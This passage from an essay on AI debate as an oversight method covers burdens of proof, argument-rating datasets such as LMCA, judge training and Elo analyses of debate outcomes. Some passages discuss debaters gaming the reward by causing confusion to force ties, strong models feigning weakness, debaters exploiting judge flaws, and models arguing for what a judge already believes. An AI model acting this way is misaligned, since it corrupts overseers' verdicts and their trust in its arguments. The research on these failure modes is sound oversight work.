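Burdens of proof can also make verdicts more accurate. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, the economist Hyun Song Shin (1994) studied an arbitrator who relies on evidence from two interested parties. The arbitrator can verify whatever the parties submit, but not how much they know. A party that shows nothing might be hiding bad news or might have found nothing, so the argument that rivals will disclose everything fails. Shin showed how the arbitrator's decision rule should change with the parties'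 information.

A simple case shows why the better-informed party should have the burden. Suppose there is one decisive document, equally likely to favour Alice or Bob. Alice has a 90% chance of finding it and Bob has a 50% chance, independently of each other. Each will show it only if it helps them. If neither shows anything, there are two explanations:

- The document favours Alice, but she missed it. When the document favours her, this happens 10% of the time.
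- The document favours Bob, but he missed it. When the document favours him, this happens 50% of the time.

So when nobody shows the document, it favours Bob with probability 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 83%. A judge who always rules against Alice in that case will be right 95% of the time overall, compared with 75% for a judge who always rules against Bob and 85% for one who tosses a coin.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared hearing both parties with having the arbitrator investigate alone. Hearing the parties was better even if the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as they were, because with a well-placed burden of proof the arbitrator can learn from contests that look inconclusive. Gordon and colleagues note that civil procedure may place the burden this way, on whoever has better access to the evidence.

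For AI debaters, the equivalent of finding the document is thinking of the argument. If a strong model and a weaker one debate to a standoff, the strong model should lose, because it would probably have found a decisive argument for its side if one existed. Developers would have to measure each model's ability separately, since a strong model could otherwise gain by pretending to be weak. Copies of one model have the same general ability, but one side may still be easier to argue. If philosophers have written far more in defence of yes than of no, the model has more material for yes, so its failure to find a good argument for yes is more significant than a failure to find one for no.

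Knowing which evidence will persuade the judge may matter less than having it. *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) models lawyers who know how the judge will interpret the evidence. If their advice is free and they disclose everything that helps their clients, the advice changes no verdict. People without lawyers may hold back helpful evidence or reveal harmful evidence, but only when doing so doesn't change the outcome. Advice does help a client if the lawyer can credibly hold back some favourable evidence, because the judge then infers less from the client's silence. Che and Severinov consider that effect bad for society.

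These results assume that nobody can fake evidence and that the judge draws the right conclusions from silence. On a conceptual question, a language model can almost always produce something that sounds like an objection, so it will rarely be silent. The judge would have to recognise bad arguments and treat them as silence. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the open problem of how the strategic choice of what to reveal affects AI debate, and under what assumptions the protocols fail.

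### Why equally good replies can deserve unequal credit

In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to choose a reply in a public debate. A speaker argues that education has improved in most of the world's capitals, and an opponent proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. The speaker has equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, but has time to mention only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another group chose Brussels.

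This looks like a mistake, because Manila tells us no more about the world's capitals than Cairo does. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that the best rule for reaching the truth can have the same feature. In their model, five independent facts each favour Alice or Bob, and the right verdict goes to whoever has at least three. Both debaters know all five facts and can't lie about them, but the judge has time for only two arguments. There are 32 possible combinations. They worked out how often the best rule for each type of debate gives the wrong verdict:

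| Type of debate | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Alice makes two arguments | 4 |
| Each makes one argument at the same time | 5 (on average) |
| Alice makes one argument, then Bob replies | 3 |

The rule that gets only three wrong specifies which replies are acceptable:

| If Alice uses fact | Bob wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

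Under this rule, facts 1 and 3 don't count as answers to each other, although all five facts are equally important. Limiting the acceptable replies gives the judge extra information. If Alice uses fact 1 and Bob replies with anything except fact 2, the judge learns that fact 2 also favours Alice. Similarly, listeners may take a reply about Cairo as an admission that education has got worse in Manila too.

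The more capable a debater is, the more strongly an evasive reply suggests that no direct answer exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a direct answer to an objection exists. If a debater who would find it 90% of the time changes the subject, that chance falls to about 9%. If the debater would find it only 50% of the time, the chance falls to about 33%. A judge should therefore count evasion more heavily against a strong model than against a weak one.

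In the scanner debate, a direct reply to (d) might be that a woman can become a widow because of a death in another city, so some facts about a person do depend on what happens to others. The opponent could answer that surviving isn't like being a widow, and both sides would still be discussing the right issue. A remark about clone films doesn't address that issue. If a very capable model offers nothing better, that is some evidence against (c). But there may be a better reply that the model missed, as did everyone who wrote its training texts.

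Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule that never gives the wrong verdict in their model, though it breaks their restriction that debaters may only present true evidence. Alice names three facts that she says favour her, and Bob wins only if he can show that one of them favours him. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would catch lies in a similar way, with one side making a large claim and the other refuting a small part of it.

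The rule also suggests making the stronger model Bob, the checker, when accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one. If Bob spots a false item only half the time, half of Alice's lies succeed. However, a weaker Alice might fail to make the case for some true claims.

### Deciding what to do and deciding what is true

One objection is that burdens of proof tell us how to act, not what to believe. If the prosecution fails to prove a murder charge, the court acquits the accused without learning who committed the murder. Treating a lack of proof as proof of the opposite is a fallacy called the argument from ignorance. It is also controversial how far legal methods for assigning burdens apply to everyday arguments, as *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) notes.

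Shin's work answers part of this objection, because placing the burden well can make verdicts more accurate. But that depends on knowing which side was more likely to find the decisive evidence. A burden based only on the cost of mistakes has a different effect: it makes one verdict stronger evidence and the other weaker. Suppose that under an even-handed rule the judge says yes 70% of the time when yes is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Under a strict burden on yes, these figures might fall to 40% and 5%. Starting from 50%, the probability of yes would become:

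| Rule | After a verdict for yes | After a verdict against yes |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 70% | 30% |
| Strict burden on yes | 89% | 39% |

Under the strict rule, anyone who hears yes has good reason to believe it. Anyone who hears no has learned fairly little.

The best defence of burdens of proof is that overseers often have to act before anyone knows the truth. If the company in the earlier example postpones deciding whether to give its models the research, the immediate effect is the same as refusing. If the models are already doing the research, postponing lets them continue. Either way, one side wins by default. An explicit rule makes that default a deliberate choice, which people can criticise, and the overseer can still report separately how likely the claim seems.

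### A third verdict: "not settled"

Instead of naming a winner, the judge could say that the question isn't settled. Whether this is worth doing depends on how bad each mistake is compared with waiting for more evidence. Suppose wrongly accepting a claim has a loss of 9, wrongly rejecting it has a loss of 1, and waiting has a loss of 0.5 whether or not the claim is true. If p is the probability that the claim is true, accepting has a lower expected loss than waiting only if 9(1 − p) < 0.5, which means p must be above about 0.94, and rejecting does only if p < 0.5. Between those values, the overseer should wait. If waiting has a loss of 0.9 or more, it is never better than both alternatives, and the overseer can use the simple threshold of accepting when p is above 0.9 and rejecting when it is below.

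Language models seem reluctant to use the third verdict when they act as judges. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built the No-Consensus benchmark from ten sets of questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. They had five models answer the questions directly, judge short arguments for each side, and debate copies of themselves for three rounds, with a third copy as judge. The models could always choose a neutral answer or declare a tie.

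All five models took sides much more often when comparing two arguments than when answering directly. On controversial questions, their rate of neutral responses fell by 79 to 96 percentage points. After full debates, it was still 35 to 75 points lower than for direct answers. There were a few exceptions on other topics. For example, both of Meta's Llama models were more neutral about ambiguous stories after a debate than when they answered directly.

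The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The comparison also mixes two questions, since a direct answer of "debatable" is about the topic, while a tie means that the two debaters argued equally well. Someone can think that a topic is debatable and still think that one side argued better. Radharapu and colleagues add that disagreement among people doesn't always make neutrality the right response.

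Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that the side that wins a debate is right. Some of the judges' habits also look like unwritten burdens of persuasion. When scientific evidence was mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, the models tended to answer no, and on constitutional disputes they relied on precedent. The side arguing for yes or for a change therefore had more to prove.

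Allowing a verdict of "not settled" creates problems, especially in training. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie ("not settled") 0, and the false side wins 30% of debates. Its average reward is −0.4. If it confuses matters enough that 80% of debates end in ties, and still wins 30% of the rest, its average rises to −0.08, so training would encourage confusing arguments. Admitting doubt might also hurt an honest debater. In the experiment by Henselmans and colleagues, failed defences tended to contain more hedging, though this doesn't show that the hedging caused the low scores.

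Judges could also overuse the third verdict, "not settled", since almost every conceptual question is unsettled in some sense. In the debates Radharapu and colleagues ran, the rate of ties depended mainly on the judge. With Claude 3.5 Haiku judging, 8% to 11% of debates ended in ties, whichever model was debating. With the smaller Llama model judging, 62% to 65% did. Unless the designers define "not settled", how often a debate gets that verdict will depend more on the judge than on the arguments.

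One solution is to use different rules for training and for reporting. In training, one side can bear a burden of persuasion, so that every standoff counts as a win for the other. The side with the burden then gains nothing by causing confusion, though its opponent still can. The user can be told "not settled" whenever neither answer leads by a fixed margin or, as in some protocols, whenever a little human error could reverse the result. For example, if yes has the burden, the weights are 0.7 for yes and 0.5 for no, and the required margin is 0.3, the no side gets the reward, but the user learns that the question is still open and that yes had the better argument.

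## Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Proof standards and attack graphs both require somebody to rate the arguments. Cooper and colleagues think people can do this even when they disagree about the answer. They argue that on philosophical questions, evaluating an argument is less contentious and subjective than evaluating a conclusion. They think arguments are easier to evaluate in context, and sometimes when people rate one aspect at a time. They also think that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

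Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that our moral intuitions depend on more than consequences. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a man in front of it to save the five. Or he could object that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of well-being, because adding one more happy person to an infinite total doesn't make it larger.

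Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. They can also agree that the trolley objection is more central but will always rely on intuition, while the infinity objection is easy to make very solid, and that the infinity objection would be almost irrelevant if Alice had said she was only discussing finite cases.

As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept that the same arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This shows that philosophers agree on which arguments deserve an answer, but not that they agree on how strong those arguments are, which is what a judge needs to know.

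### The LMCA dataset

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset for measuring how well AI models judge arguments. It contains position texts, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The version described in September 2025 had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. The August 2026 release has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Many of the positions come from books, blogs and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version, and the researchers chose some of those because the best AI judges disagreed about them.

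Raters don't see who wrote a critique, though they can often guess. They take about 5 to 15 minutes over a short one and give it seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much it would damage the position if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
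| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

A critique can be strong without being central. Suppose a text says that AI agents with perfect memory are potentially very dangerous, and a critique describes an agent that remembers a lot and is harmless. The critique refutes the claim that such agents must be dangerous, so its strength is high. But the text only said they could be, so the critique's centrality is very low. Raters choose the overall score by starting from strength multiplied by centrality, which measures how much of the position the critique refutes.

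The product of centrality and strength is also more reliable than either score alone. One critique in the dataset is against approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave it a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67. Another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. They disagreed about the critique's exact target, but their products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave it an overall score of 0.35.

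Several of the rating rules would be useful in a debate. An appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength, and neither does a complaint that a text fails to justify its claims, unless the critic specifies which claims. Adding bad arguments to a good one lowers the critique's correctness but not its strength. If a position is ambiguous, the rater mainly considers the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, so a critic gains little by attacking the weakest one.

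*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an older scheme, which rates arguments on cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. Effectiveness is the power to persuade an audience, including through emotional appeal and the speaker's credibility. LMCA has no score for persuasiveness, so it is better suited to testing whether a judge can tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one.

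### A critique that only looks right

One position in LMCA concerns the view, usually credited to David Hume, that nobody can derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is. The text offers this counterexample:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
- So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look like plain statements of fact. One critique is that the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone who rejects all morality could accept it. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated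 this critique between 0.95 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique 0.9 and called it excellent. It correctly identified the premise as describing a belief, but still wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content."

The conclusion of both critiques is that the argument fails to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought", so somebody who checked only the model's conclusion would have marked it right. Rating the critiques separately exposes the mistake. This matters in training because a judge like this would reward a debater almost as much for the bad critique as for the good one.

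### How closely the raters agree

Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of ratings with a measure they call a loss, which is zero if the ratings are identical. As long as the critique is reasonably clear, half of the loss comes from the difference in overall scores:

loss = 0.5 × (difference in overall) + 0.2 × (difference in strength × centrality) + 0.1 × (difference in correctness) + 0.1 × (difference in clarity) + 0.05 × (difference in dead weight) + 0.05 × (difference in single issue).

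On the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and agreed with her on the rest. Its loss was therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1, or 0.73. The expert who gave the critique 0.05 overall had a loss of 0.045.

Three other experts rated many of the same critiques as Cooper. The table compares their losses with those of GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, all measured against her first ratings:

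| Rater | Critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The experts were closer to Cooper than the model was, though the margins of error overlap in Kastner's case. The gaps aren't very large, and some of the experts' disagreement came from carelessness or misreading rather than philosophical differences.

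Four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two more rated some of them, to find out how much disagreement would remain after discussion. They then discussed their differences in seven to eight hours of meetings, and further in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

Before the discussion, each rater's scores had an average loss of 0.08 to 0.13 against the group's final average. Afterwards the range was 0.06 to 0.07, and in almost every case the raters ended up within 0.3 of each other. GPT-5's average loss was 0.17. Some of the raters' final closeness to the average is automatic, because each person's ratings are part of it, and people who talk for eight hours may converge for bad reasons despite their instructions. But the most common causes of large disagreements,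 such as reading a text differently, were ones that discussion ought to fix.

They largely agreed on how strong one critique was but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. The thesis predicts this result, but it comes from only one critique.

### The disagreements that remained

Three large disagreements survived the discussion. One was about what a text meant, and the raters went on finding each other's readings implausible.

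Another critique used an intuition pump, an example designed to draw out a particular intuition, against the position that only other people's interference can make someone unfree. The example compared someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so according to the critique it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling each rater found the comparison.

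The last was about whether a position had already taken the critique into account. The text proposed that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, relocating households if necessary, to equalise access to schools and other services. The critique replied that people have a right to choose where to live. The critique adds little if anyone making this proposal must already have considered that objection. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

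Context also complicated ratings elsewhere in the dataset. One text argues that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic can reply that the deaf child is no worse off, because with a different choice that child would never have existed. This reply relies on a "person-affecting" view, on which an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Many people find the view compelling at first, but it has some very counterintuitive consequences. The raters tried to balance how strong the reply seems at first against how strong it seems to someone who knows those consequences, and they didn't always weigh the two in the same way.

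Cooper and colleagues say these difficulties support their claim that arguments are easier to rate in context. This explanation is plausible, and researchers could easily test it directly by having people rate the same critiques with and without the background. If the claim is right, debates have an advantage over isolated critiques, because the earlier turns show what each side has already considered. Context would help less with the intuition about the missing legs, since the raters all understood the example.

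### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues at the research organisation Redwood Research and at Anthropic combined LMCA with two other tests to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because experts don't agree perfectly, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

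ACCoRD, the benchmark of consistency checks, makes up another 20% of the index. Models wrote all of the almost 14,000 checks in the full set, which are of 18 types. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers approved by hand.

The remaining 20% is DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. They concern situations in which somebody can accurately predict the model's behaviour or the model deals with copies of itself. These questions have right answers. The researchers exclude 130 questions about models' attitudes from the index.

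*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses questions that divide in the same way. One is whether to cooperate with an exact copy of yourself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. This is an attitude question because decision theorists disagree about the answer. A capability question is whether Alice should put on a sleep mask before facing a demon that fills transparent boxes based on its predictions of her choices.

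If LMCA has a ceiling of 85 and the other two have ceilings of 100, the ceiling for the index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Claude Opus 5 led on August 10, 2026, with a score of 73.6, give or take 2.1. Claude Fable 5 had already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so most of the remaining room for improvement was in LMCA and ACCoRD. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year. Newer models probably score higher.

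A higher index doesn't always mean that a model has become a better judge of contested arguments. Part of the index measures consistency, and a consistently biased judge can do well on that. Another part measures skill on questions that have answers. The LMCA score is the most relevant to debate, but it is a correlation, so a judge who rated every critique 0.2 too high would get the same score as one who rated them all correctly. That error wouldn't matter much when comparing two objections, but it would when deciding whether an objection is good enough to defeat a claim.

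LMCA can also test how well models write arguments. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing critiques. Cooper and colleagues found these ratings fairly accurate and hope to add such a test to the index.

### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve the model Qwen 3.6-27B with a few hundred of Cooper's ratings. For each critique, the model must give a digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. Its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives to each. Training shifts those probabilities towards Cooper's rating.

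The experimenters tested whether the model ranked unseen critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. The penalty for each mistake was the gap between the expert's two ratings, so reversing critiques that she rated 0.45 and 0.43 added a penalty of only 0.02, while reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 added 0.8.

The untrained model was bad at recognising worthless critiques, especially when a language model had written them. These are its ratings, in one test, of critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

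| Author of the critiques | Number | Average rating | Rated 0.9 or higher | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Training closed about half of the gap between this model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In a follow-up on one part of the data, training for longer cut the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053 with only 262 rated critiques. So a small amount of expert work can improve a model a lot, at least at predicting that expert's ratings.

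It is less clear what the model learned. The untrained version may have overrated fluent, confident prose. Other AI judges had helped to pick the critiques, which would favour bad critiques that AI judges overrate, so the selection could also explain part of the result. The trained version may also have learned to mark down text that sounds like a language model. That habit would improve its results on LMCA, where the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. It would be useless in AI debate, where models write every argument.

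Rewording the critiques barely changed the ratings and left the improvement intact, so the model hadn't just memorised phrases, but it could still be relying on features that rewording doesn't change. A better test for debate would use only good and bad critiques written by the same model.

Another possible remedy is to give models time to reason, since Opus 4 went wrong in the Aunt Dahlia example without thinking very much. But in the 2025 tests, Cooper and colleagues found that models' built-in "thinking" modes made little difference and sometimes hurt performance. They suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over. In the more recent experiment, however, reasoning first reduced Opus 4.8's ranking error from 0.065 to 0.050.

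The next step would be to use such a judge to train models to argue better, though *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* expects the models to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another reason for caution is that *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that training language models in moral argument, with rewards based on their own judgments, makes them decisive but pliable.

### From good arguments to true conclusions

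A perfect LMCA score would mean that a model rates arguments exactly as a few people do. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and most of the other ratings in the 2025 version came from her co-authors. They used the same rubric and discussed their disagreements. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

If the raters share a mistaken intuition, their agreement will hide it. The rubric requires them to consider what most people would find intuitive as well as their own reactions, which protects the ratings from one person's unusual intuitions but not from a widespread error. Suppose all six raters found it obvious that whether I survive cannot depend on what happens to someone else, as argument (d) in the scanner debate claims. They would all rate (d) highly as an objection to the one-copy rule (c), and the models that did the same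 would score best.

Raters may also favour arguments because they like the conclusions. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measures this tendency, called belief bias, in language models by comparing their accuracy on arguments whose logic and believability agree with their accuracy on arguments where the two conflict. Researchers could test for a similar bias in LMCA by first asking raters for their own view of each position, then checking whether they rate critiques that support their view more generously. A large effect would undermine the approach, because the ratings would mostly reflect raters' opinions of the conclusions.

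Even unbiased ratings would support a conclusion only if better arguments tend to have truer conclusions. Cooper and colleagues defend this by observing that people typically use arguments to reach conclusions in philosophy, but people could be wrong to rely on them. Marcoci and colleagues provide better evidence. In their experiment, raters usually preferred the explanation with the more accurate answer, but the problems had known solutions.

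Under the rubric, raters imagine that they haven't yet thought of any critique, then judge how far this one should change their minds. A critique can deserve a high rating by that standard even if there is a good answer to it, so the ratings also aren't meant to predict which arguments will survive further debate.

### Combining ratings into a verdict

The rubric suggests how to get from ratings to a conclusion. If a critique's strength times its centrality is p, someone who fully believed the statement it criticizes should reduce their belief from 1 to 1 − p. If the critique is of an argument, it cancels a proportion p of whatever confidence the argument had added. Suppose an argument for free will raised someone's confidence that people have free will from 40% to 60%, and p is 0.5 for a critique of that argument. Their confidence should fall back to about 50%. Even a complete refutation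 would only return them to 40%, because refuting an argument for free will doesn't show that people lack it.

With several independent critiques, the natural extension is to multiply the shares of belief that each one leaves. Critiques with products of 0.5 and 0.3 would leave 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, of the original belief. But when critiques overlap, this badly overstates their combined effect. An AI could write the same weak objection in fifty ways, each with a product of 0.05, and the formula would leave 0.95^50, or about 8%. Somebody has to group the critiques by the point they make and count each point once.

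Replies can enter the calculation as critiques of critiques. The result is the DF-QuAD formula from the discussion of attack graphs, in which an argument keeps its starting strength times one minus the strength of its attacker. Suppose that in the scanner debate we start with full belief in (a), the claim that memory and character make the replica the same woman. Raters give 0.9 to the two-copies objection (b) and 0.8 to the one-copy rule (c) as a reply to it. They disagree about (d) as much as the LMCA raters disagreed about the missing legs, with ratings from 0.35 to 0.78:

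| Rating of (d) | What remains of (c) | What remains of (b) | What remains of (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

If the judge says yes whenever at least half of the belief in (a) remains, the verdict depends on which rater's intuition about (d) we use, even if the raters agree perfectly about the other arguments. Rating arguments separately at least shows this, so an overseer could report that the answer depends on (d) and give both results.

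The ratings could also count a reply twice. Under the LMCA rubric, a critique loses some strength if a minor and obvious change to the position would avoid it. Adding the condition that there is only one copy is arguably such a change, so raters may already have marked (b) down because of (c). Entering (c) as a separate reply would then penalise (b) again. Ratings meant for an attack graph would need a stricter rule, under which raters ignore every reply not yet in the debate.

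During training, developers could avoid the problem of combining ratings by rewarding each debater for the quality of its own arguments instead of for winning. They then wouldn't need a rule about which side loses a standoff. But the reward would depend entirely on the judge's ability to rate single arguments. With the untrained Qwen model as judge, more than a quarter of the worthless model-written critiques in the test would have earned nearly the highest reward.

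## Does the more persuasive or more capable debater win?

A judge can only rate the arguments that the debaters come up with, and a stronger debater usually comes up with better ones. So there are three different reasons why a debater might win:

- Skill: it argues better than its opponent.
- Truth: it has the correct answer, which gives it better material.
- Ease: its answer is easier to defend, whether or not it is true. The answer may be familiar or quick to state, while the rival answer needs a long explanation.

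The Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, gives a simple way to add these up. A player whose rating is d points above the opponent's should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a debate, let d be the total advantage of the true side:

d = skill advantage + truth advantage + ease advantage.

A term is negative when it favours the false side. Suppose that being right is worth 100 points.

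| More skilled debater | Easier side | d | True side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | 100 | 64% |
| True side, by 200 | Neither | 300 | 85% |
| False side, by 200 | Neither | −100 | 36% |
| Neither | False side, by 200 | −100 | 36% |

With the truth advantage alone, the true side wins 64% of debates. Against an opponent who is 200 points stronger, it wins 36%, so the judge is wrong almost two times out of three. The last row shows the same result with equally skilled debaters.

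Self-play removes the skill gap, because both debaters are copies of one model. When two different models debate, experimenters can make them swap sides and debate again, so that skill favours neither answer overall. The skill gap still makes the verdicts noisier, however. If one model is 200 points stronger, the true side wins 85% of the time when that model defends it and 36% when the other one does, or 60% on average. With a gap of 600 points, the average would be only 52%, barely better than chance.

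Neither method removes the advantage of having the easier answer to defend, because that advantage stays with the answer whoever argues for it. On checkable questions, experimenters can average over many questions, and if ease is unrelated to truth, it will help the true side about as often as it hurts. On a conceptual question, they can see only that one answer tends to win. Suppose that yes wins 64% of self-play debates about the woman in the scanner, which corresponds to a 100-point advantage. Yes might be true, with truth giving it the 100 points and neither side easier to defend. Or yes might be false, which puts it 100 points behind, but 200 points easier to defend, which leaves it 100 points ahead. Running more debates would make the 64% more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between these explanations.

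If debaters choose their own answers, a more capable model may win more often partly because it is right more often. That depends on whether it chooses the answer it rates most likely to be correct or the one it rates most likely to persuade the judge.

### Four models debate 145 contested questions

Carro and colleagues ran debates on moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and their results show how these causes mix when there is no answer key. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each had three turns of about 200 words. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged all the debates. Much stronger models are now available, and a different judge might have given different results.

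In simultaneous debates, o3 had a win rate above 0.7, averaged over both sides of each question. Its Elo rating was 110.7.

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Elo prediction for o3 | o3's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | 70% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | 76% | 80% |

Every model argued both sides, so neither truth nor ease can explain o3's lead. It was better at persuading this judge.

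But the winner seems to have depended more on which answer a debater argued for than on which model it was. The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question in the simultaneous debates, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same answer. The figure was 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% in consultancies. Some of this is chance, since 24 coin tosses give an average majority of about 58%. By comparison, the stronger model in each pair won only about 64% of the time on average.

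Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs explain much of this consistency. Many of the questions were also lopsided, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, or whether to make fun of a stranger's height to amuse friends. The favoured answer to questions like these is probably both right and easier to defend. One of the collections that supplied the questions also includes whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. It would be much harder to explain why a judge kept giving the same verdict on that question. The researchers had also dropped every question on which rewording changed a model's opinion, which probably removed many of the closest ones.

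Speaking last also helped. In the sequential debates, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, and the first could not answer the second's final turn. The second debater won significantly more than half the time in every pairing but one of the six, o3 against Gemini. Simultaneous debates avoid this problem because neither side sees the other's argument until both have finished the round.

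### Arguing for what a model believes

Before each sequential debate and each consultancy, Carro and colleagues described the judge to one model and let it choose which side to defend. The judge was designed to disagree with the model and might be, for example, a vindictive person who approves of vigilante justice. All four models often chose the side they had previously rejected, but they rarely did so when they were given no description of the judge.

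The models were instructed to persuade the judge, so this doesn't show that their beliefs had changed. The result still matters for the original proposal, in which debaters choose their own answers. If a debater wins by choosing the answer the judge already believes, training will teach it to tell people what they want to hear, and its skill will make that answer sound well supported.

All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the answer they had given before the experiment. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the models' own answers could also have been easier to defend. If the judge and the debaters mostly share the same opinions, a model that argues for its own belief is usually also defending the side the judge prefers.

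A cleaner test would have two models that disagree about a question each defend the same answer against the same opponent. The answer's general plausibility would be the same in both debates, so if the model that believed it did better than its usual rating predicts, sincerity would be a more likely explanation.

Another result seems to point the other way. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which. It more often chose the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

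The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments, though they say it is unclear how far this applies to AI. The less popular side may also need more explanation. Whatever the reason, the kind of argument that did worse in debates got higher marks for quality. Those marks didn't measure how far an argument refuted its target, which the raters of the LMCA dataset score as "strength". Rewarding debaters for clarity and evidence alone could therefore favour well-presented arguments that don't refute their targets.

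### Persuasive debaters with a text to quote

Carro and colleagues could measure sincerity but not truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that persuasive debaters help judges find the truth. Its debates were like those Michael and colleagues had run between people, but the debaters were language models. They argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not see, and their quotations from the stories were verified.

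Researchers made debaters more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the one a judge would probably find most convincing. Some debaters also revised their arguments after receiving criticism. Neither method required an answer key. The researchers then held a tournament between 20 debaters and gave each one two ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong answers. Debaters generally did better when defending correct answers, and this advantage was larger for those that were more persuasive overall.

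Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With the most persuasive debaters, in debates between two copies of one model, the judges' results were:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In Elo terms, accuracy of 76% in self-play is equivalent to a truth advantage of about 200 points, and 88% to about 350.

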